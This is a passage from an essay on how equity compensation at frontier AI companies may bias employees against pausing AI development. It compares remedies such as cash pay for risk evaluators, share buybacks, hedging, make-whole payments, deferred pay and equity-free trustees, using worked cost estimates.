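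Scholl was most concerned about risk evaluators, and his argument is strongest for them. One commenter doubted that anyone should have such a job if money could sway their judgment. Another answered that the evidence will rarely make it obvious that human survival is at stake, and that even honourable people rationalise when the facts are unclear. Evaluators work with unclear facts every day. They also gain little from the credibility that comes with owning shares, because the company needs them to be right and already has to listen to them.

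Her expected loss depends heavily on the length of the pause. If she holds $10 million in equity and her report raises the chance of a pause by 40 percentage points, reporting costs her about $52,000 on average for a six-week halt, and between $1.3 million and $2.2 million for a year-long unilateral pause. Her report would have much less influence on a coordinated slowdown, which other companies or governments would also have to accept. Equity therefore probably does little to stop her reporting a problem that engineers can fix in a month, but it is more likely to affect her when she suspects the problem has no quick solution.

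Executives have the most money at stake. Forbes estimated Dario Amodei's wealth at $19.8 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). But an executive who gave up every share would still have her position, her reputation and years of belief that her company is the safest one. Karnofsky similarly said he could not claim to be impartial while married to a company's president, "equity or no". Taking equity away from executives might therefore improve their judgment less than taking it away from evaluators, even though executives' stakes are thousands of times larger. Equity should still make an executive prefer a coordinated slowdown to stopping alone, as many executives already do for competitive reasons.

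A former employee has no unvested equity or job to lose, and she no longer works with the colleagues whom Thomas considers the stronger influence. Her remaining shares may even add to her credibility if she asks for something that could lower their value. In his thread, Coxon supported agreements between American companies to control the pace of development, and said that avoiding a global race might take costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. Either could lower the value of the OpenAI shares he still owned.

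Coxon may have paid some of that cost already. Within days of his post, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an Israeli report, leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. If Coxon did contribute to the delay, he also postponed when he could freely sell his own shares.

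## Pay designs meant to make staff indifferent to a pause

An employee is financially indifferent to a pause if her total pay is the same whether or not it happens. People have proposed several ways to achieve this, mostly in short forum posts that do not work out the costs.

Let V be the value of her stake before the pause, f the fraction of it that the pause would destroy, and M any payment she gets only if the pause happens. She is indifferent when

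M = f × V

If an employee's stake is worth V and a pause would cut its value by a fraction f, she needs a payment of M = fV to be financially indifferent to the pause. With a $10 million stake and a 30 percent fall, M has to be $3 million. Paying her in cash instead of equity, or buying her shares, reduces V to zero. Spreading her holdings over several companies, or paying her in claims that behave like debt, reduces f. A make-whole payment provides M without changing V or f.

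The condition has to hold after tax and for pauses of different lengths, and it has to account for any job or unvested equity she might lose. On the rough estimates above, f is about 1 percent for a six-week halt and 33 to 55 percent for a year-long unilateral pause, so a fixed bonus would overpay her for the short one and underpay her for the long one.

### Cash pay for risk evaluators

The simplest proposal, from Adam Scholl's 2024 post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, is to pay cash to the people who judge whether models are safe. Early debates about AI risk often concerned elaborate schemes, such as confining an AI to answering questions, but Scholl thinks the companies are failing at something far more basic. One reader liked that the change looks easy to make, because whether a company makes it would then be informative.

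Suppose a company employs 200 people who judge risk and would normally give each of them $5 million of equity over four years. Paying them the same amount in cash instead would cost $250 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026. Other shareholders would get part of that back because the company would issue fewer shares.

Candidates might not see the two offers as equal. Anthropic staff who kept their shares in April 2026 had more than tripled their money by November, and a rival that offers shares also offers the chance of a similar gain. The company would have to pay a premium to compete, or recruit people who want to avoid the conflict of interest.

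Deciding who counts as a risk evaluator is also hard. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, internal experts draft the company's risk reports. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development. Paying only the drafters in cash instead of equity would remove a bias from the draft, but a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares would still help make the decision.

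### Buybacks and guaranteed pay during a pause

A 2023 forum post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, argues that the engineers who build the most capable models tend to have high status and long service, so they could rally their colleagues against a pause, as OpenAI's staff had just rallied for Altman. They could also take their knowledge to a rival. The pausing company would then fall behind, and another company would sooner reach the abilities that had prompted the pause.

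The post recommends keeping these engineers content. A company could run an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause and warn staff if a pause looks likely within a year. It could also keep a current plan for moving people to other work, and offer unhappy staff paid leave, for several years if necessary. One reader suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if training stops. A second reader pointed out that software companies reorganise all the time, and that the people who run servers or clean data could carry on as before. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers in the summer of 2026 suggests that the second reader was right, at least for a short pause.

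Paid leave is cheap compared with equity. A year of leave for 1,000 researchers with salaries of $500,000 would cost $500 million. The researchers would keep their income and continue vesting, but the shares that vest would be worth less.

For that reason, other readers wanted companies to pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value when work on more capable models stops, and to buy back the shares that staff already own. A buyback at the market price makes nobody poorer, but it takes a lot of cash. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on its August 2026 buyback, which was only about 3 percent of its staff's holdings if they still owned close to the 26 percent of the company they had after the restructuring. Staff can also decline to sell, as many at Anthropic apparently did in April. A voluntary buyback therefore does least to change the incentives of the employees who are most confident in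 the company's growth, who are also the most likely to resist a pause.

A company that already knows it is about to pause cannot buy its staff's shares at the old price, because it would be shifting their losses to other shareholders without telling those shareholders. It has to buy the shares early, when nobody feels any urgency to do so.

One commenter on the 2023 post doubted that paying engineers to stay idle would achieve much. He argued that few people have the relevant skills only because few have had access to large computing clusters, and that tens of thousands more would learn them if there were demand. He added that AI that improves itself might eventually make human researchers unnecessary. If he is right, guaranteed pay would keep a company's staff loyal for some months but would not stop its rivals.

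### Selling or hedging one's own exposure

An employee can also try to remove the exposure herself. In the 2023 dialogue *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?*, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout had an offer from Google DeepMind that included Google shares vesting monthly over four years. He was concerned that "I might get more money for making societally risky plays". He and another forum user looked for a way to fix the value of the shares at the current price. They considered these methods:

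- **Advance sale.** A buyer agrees to pay today's price for each instalment as it vests, and the contract ends if he leaves Google.
- **Short sale.** He borrows Google shares, sells them now, and returns them later as his own shares vest.
- **Collar.** He buys the right to sell his shares at a set price, and pays for it by selling someone else the right to buy them at the same price.
- **Donation.** He gives away whatever his shares are worth above today's value.

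Short selling is dangerous for an employee hedging unvested shares because he might leave before they vest. Suppose he is due 10,000 shares worth $100 each and sells 10,000 borrowed ones. After a year he has received 2,500 shares, the price has doubled, and he resigns. He still has to return 7,500 borrowed shares, which he sold for $750,000 and which now cost $1.5 million to buy. A collar creates a similar problem, because the other party can demand shares that he never received.

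An advance sale has the opposite weakness. If the share price doubles, the employee gets half of what his shares are worth and has a reason to leave. Leaving would end the contract just when the buyer would have profited. If the price halves, he has a reason to stay, and the buyer overpays every month. A sensible buyer would charge for this risk.

The donation plan does not make him indifferent to a pause, because he gives up any gain from a rising share price but still bears the loss if a pause lowers it. TurnTrout added that he would have a smaller conflict of interest if he wanted the charity to get the money.

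TurnTrout's partner in the dialogue thought it would be very hard to become neutral for less than 2 percent of the equity's value, and quite likely possible for 10 percent, or $20,000 to $100,000 on a $1 million grant. The partner considered setting up a small fund to buy alignment researchers' equity on such terms, and guessed that they would pay about 5 percent. TurnTrout was willing to pay 2 percent, but he did not think equity would change him much, and said he could adopt a more expensive strategy if he ever became important. His partner answered that people might trust him with the "stop button" only if he had already signed away his exposure.

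Google's insider trading policy forbids employees to hedge Google stock, which TurnTrout concluded "probably kills most workarounds". Such bans are common, because companies want staff to gain when the share price rises and don't want them to trade on inside information. Lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging too. American tax law is another obstacle, because if a hedge removes nearly all the risk from appreciated shares, the law treats it as a sale. The Anthropic employee who bought 10,000 shares at $1.30 would owe about $303,000 in tax if she hedged them at the offer price.

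A company could exempt its safety staff from its own ban at almost no cost. Without an exemption, an employee at a listed company can still sell her shares on the day they vest, leaving her exposed only through her unvested shares.

### Make-whole payments

A make-whole payment compensates staff for the equity value they lose when a defined pause begins. For example, if staff own 15 percent of a company worth $900 billion and a pause cuts its value by 30 percent, their $135 billion stake loses $40.5 billion.

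Paying staff $40.5 billion in cash would not fully compensate them, because the payment itself lowers the value of their shares. Staff own 15 percent of the company, so they lose 15 cents in share value on every dollar it pays out. Full compensation is $40.5 billion divided by 0.85, or $47.6 billion. The company could also compensate them with new shares, or buy all their shares at the pre-pause price.

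| Method | Cash the company needs | Staff's share of the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payment | $47.6 billion | 15 percent |
| New shares | None | 21.4 percent |
| Buying all staff shares at the old price | $135 billion | None |

With each method, the other shareholders bear the whole $270 billion loss. Their holdings were worth $765 billion, so they lose 35 percent instead of 30. Staff become indifferent to a pause, while investors have a stronger reason to oppose one. Issuing new shares saves cash, but it leaves staff with more to lose if the pause is prolonged, and the company would then have to issue even more.

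The company would owe the money when its revenue was weakest. If it paused alone, customers could move to rivals. According to Anthropic's prospectus, two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and many large clients had no long-term contract. The company could set money aside in advance. thezvi counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before the listing, enough to cover the bill in the example, but its much larger commitments to rent chips would draw on the same money. If a company has no separate reserve, its promise to compensate staff is worth least in a pause that threatens its survival.

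If the company covers only 100 evaluators and managers who hold $10 million each, a 30 percent loss on their equity would cost it $300 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of covering all staff. The other staff would still bear the loss on their own equity, and they could threaten to resign together.

Tax further raises the cost of make-whole payments. Suppose an early employee in California loses $3 million on shares whose value is almost all gain. She would have paid about 37 percent tax when she sold them, so she loses $1.89 million after tax. A make-whole payment is taxed as wages, and a high earner like her keeps about half of it. She therefore needs $3.78 million, about a quarter more than her pre-tax loss. Holders of unvested stock units don't need the extra, because their shares would have been taxed as wages anyway.

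### Defining the pause and measuring the loss

A make-whole contract has to state which events count as a pause, and executives tend to avoid the word. If only a formal declaration by the board triggers the payment, executives could avoid billions of dollars in payments by calling a halt a "delay". A contract triggered by any postponed training run would also pay staff for delays caused by ordinary technical problems.

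Anthropic's own policy shows how hard it is to define such a trigger. The policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". No money depended on that wording. If $40 billion did, staff and shareholders would probably go to court over it. A government order to stop would be the easiest trigger to define, but it would most likely apply to several companies at once, and staff lose less in that case anyway.

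Measuring the loss is also difficult. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it confirmed its winter delay, so a contract based on that day's price would have paid nothing, even if the delay had made the rise smaller. The contract could instead compare the company's shares with those of its rivals, but this can overpay or underpay staff. If one company pauses alone and its shares fall 30 percent while its rivals' shares rise 20 percent because customers switch to them, the gap is 50 points and staff receive far more than they lost. If a coordinated slowdown lowers every company's shares by 15 percent, the gap is zero and staff receive nothing. A private company may also have no new share price for months.

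### Pauses that staff call for the money

A guarantee can also make a pause profitable for employees. Suppose a company's shares are at $100 and an employee with 100,000 of them learns that the company's next model is disappointing. She expects the price to fall to $60. If a pause entitles her to compensation for any fall below $100, she is $4 million better off with a pause, whatever the model's risks. Outsiders who suspected this would take the company's safety warnings less seriously.

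The contract could use the average share price over the previous year, which is harder to exploit, but a fast-growing company's average may be far below its current price. If the shares rose steadily from $40 to $100 over the year, the average would be about $70, and staff would get no compensation for a pause that lowered the price to $70. The contract could also cover only 90 percent of the loss. If a pause cut the value of an employee's $10 million holding by 30 percent, she would then lose $300,000 instead of $3 million. That removes most of her reason to oppose a necessary pause and leaves her a small reason not to want an unnecessary one. She could still profit from a pause if she expected the shares to fall steeply anyway, so the people who decide whether to pause should be outside the scheme.

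Paying the money in monthly instalments to people who stay would help the company keep its engineers. It would also give them a reason to prolong the pause, at least if they receive another payment for each month it lasts.

Guarantees also give employees less reason to avoid a training run that could make a pause necessary, because they keep all the gains if the run succeeds and get their money back if the company has to stop. Cash pay does not have this problem, because employees earn nothing extra when the run succeeds.

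### Holdings spread across rival companies

If one company pauses and customers move to its rivals, an employee who owns shares in all of them loses less than one who owns shares only in the company that paused. Suppose her employer is worth as much as all its rivals combined. Her employer pauses alone and its shares fall 30 percent. The rivals gain two-thirds of the lost value, so their shares rise 20 percent. If she has $10 million in her employer, she loses $3 million. If half of that is in the rivals instead, she loses $500,000, and if 60 percent is, she loses nothing.

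The main drawback of this design for her is that she gives up some of the extra gain if her own company wins the race. It also doesn't protect her in a coordinated slowdown, because if every company's shares fall 15 percent, she loses $1.5 million however she divides her holdings. To leave evaluators free to support an industry-wide slowdown, a company would have to follow Scholl's advice and keep them from owning shares in its rivals as well as its own.

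An employee who puts more than 60 percent in rivals profits when her own company pauses, so her conflict of interest now favors a pause. She could also break insider trading law if she buys rivals' shares knowing that her employer is about to pause. In a similar case in 2024, an American jury found a drug company employee liable for trading in a competitor's securities after he learned of a takeover of his own company.

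A company also has little reason to pay its staff in a competitor's shares, and OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded. Employees of different companies could agree to exchange part of their gains and losses, but a ban on hedging would probably cover that too.

### Deferred pay that behaves like debt

Banks have a related problem. Their shareholders gain when risky loans succeed, while depositors and taxpayers may bear the losses once the bank's own money has run out. Economists have studied whether bankers are more careful when they hold "inside debt", a fixed sum their employer owes them years later, such as a pension or deferred salary. The holder gets the full amount if the company survives and may lose it if the company fails, but gets nothing extra if it grows.

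Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance During the Crisis*, found that American banks whose chief executives held more inside debt relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better in the financial crisis that followed. This is a correlation, and cautious banks may simply prefer to pay that way. European Union rules adopt part of this idea by generally requiring banks to defer at least 40 percent of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, for four years or more.

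At an AI company, a promise to pay an employee $10 million in five years would keep almost all its value in most pauses. If a pause cuts the company's value from $900 billion to $630 billion, the company can still pay. If the pause also raises the chance that the company fails within five years from 1 to 3 percent, the employee's expected loss is $200,000, compared with $3 million if she held $10 million in shares. The promise would not make her indifferent to a long unilateral pause that could bankrupt the company, because bankruptcy is the main risk to a fixed payment. It also gives her no financial reason to care about harm beyond the company's failure, since she can't lose more than the $10 million.

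The company could go further and cancel the deferred pay of anyone who approved a model that later caused serious harm. That would give evaluators a reason to be cautious, whereas the other designs only remove a reason not to be. But it would also give them a reason to hide evidence of harm, and somebody would have to decide who was at fault. A company can also use the power to cancel earned pay to keep people quiet, as OpenAI's exit agreements showed.

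American tax law also limits when a company can pay deferred compensation. It can generally do so only on a fixed date or after one of a few specified events, such as the employee's departure or death, and a safety pause is not one of them.

### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Other measures leave pay unchanged and address the conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky's case involves several of them. When he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, one reader guessed that his wife's Anthropic shares might put him among the ten people who would lose the most money in an AI pause, and asked whether the couple would sell their equity.

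Karnofsky answered that the decision about selling the equity was his wife's and that she did not plan to sell all of it. He disclosed the holdings and said that his new job gave him no authority over grants. He wrote that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, lower the value of the equity. Readers would have to decide how much weight to give his conflict of interest.

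Disclosing a financial stake is easy, but readers must then decide how much to discount the holder's views. Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy because colleagues without his conflict could take over. At an AI company nearly everyone holds shares, so few people could step in, and a chief executive can hardly step aside from deciding whether to stop training.

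Divestment removes the stake but can bring a large tax bill all at once. US government officials who must sell an asset under ethics rules can get a certificate that postpones the tax on the gain if they reinvest the money in permitted funds. Employees of private companies have no equivalent, so a safety researcher who sells to protect her judgment pays the same tax as someone who sells for any other reason.

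Anthropic's 2026 policy already bars outside organisations that review its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. The ban also covers the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation, who also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Most of the company's own evaluators would fail this test because of their shares. Karnofsky's marriage would disqualify him whatever the couple did with their shares.

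These outside reviewers can publish criticism but can't stop a training run. Anthropic only has to use them when its trustees ask for a review, or when a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

### Directors and trustees without equity

A company can also give the decision to pause to people who own no shares. This costs very little because it involves only a handful of people. When OpenAI set up its capped-profit partnership in 2019, it announced that only a minority of its directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and that only directors without stakes could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

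Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, has five trustees, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval when it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals' models pose similar risks. That is one of the main arguments against a unilateral pause, so the trustees, who have no shares, must accept it before the company can rely on it.

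On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and both groups hold equity. The founders' special voting share disappears only if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share, and then only after another 450 days. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* also doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check, but thought the law would let the board act. The commenter argued that because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if they expected a massive loss for shareholders, provided they had weighed the shareholders' interests through a reasonable process.

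A board with the legal power to order a pause may still be unable to carry it out, as the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI suggests. Directors without shares are therefore more likely to succeed if staff are also protected from the financial loss from a pause, for instance by a make-whole payment.

### Indifference and support

Even a perfect design would remove only an employee's financial reason to oppose a pause. Her job and colleagues would still influence her, and her warnings would lose the credibility that comes from speaking against her own financial interest.

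Paying staff more than they lose in a pause would lead them to support any pause, including a needless one. The 2023 post on employee incentives instead suggests building a culture that treats small personal sacrifices as virtuous. A company could also tell every new recruit that it expects to pause one day and that the equity may lose much of its value when it does. Anthropic's reported interview question about the stock falling to zero is similar. Asking it costs the company nothing and may put off people who came mainly for the money, although a candidate can give the expected answer without meaning it.

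### What companies have adopted

No frontier AI company has announced a make-whole plan or cash-only pay for its risk evaluators. Measures such as tender offers, buybacks and shorter vesting cliffs reduce some employees' exposure, but the companies introduced them mainly to attract and reward staff.

The closest thing to a plan was a promise in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary, and to keep existing models available to partners meanwhile (Anthropic, 2023). The promise concerned the company's ability to survive a pause and did not mention staff pay, but a company that kept it would have had money to compensate its staff. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic said it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses and run exercises for incidents that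 included a pause.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and ended its general commitment to pause. Williams and Freund called this the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The employee who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others did not.

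The version in force since July 2026 contains no commitment about finances. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models above its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing", and it has stressed that it may pause whenever it sees fit.

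A make-whole contract is harder to write when the chief executive has discretion over pauses. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified in advance which test results would stop training, and a contract could have used the same results as its trigger. The company's winter delay did not depend on any published threshold, so a contract would have had to cover a delay that the chief executive could start and end as he chose, and for which he could also decide what to call it.
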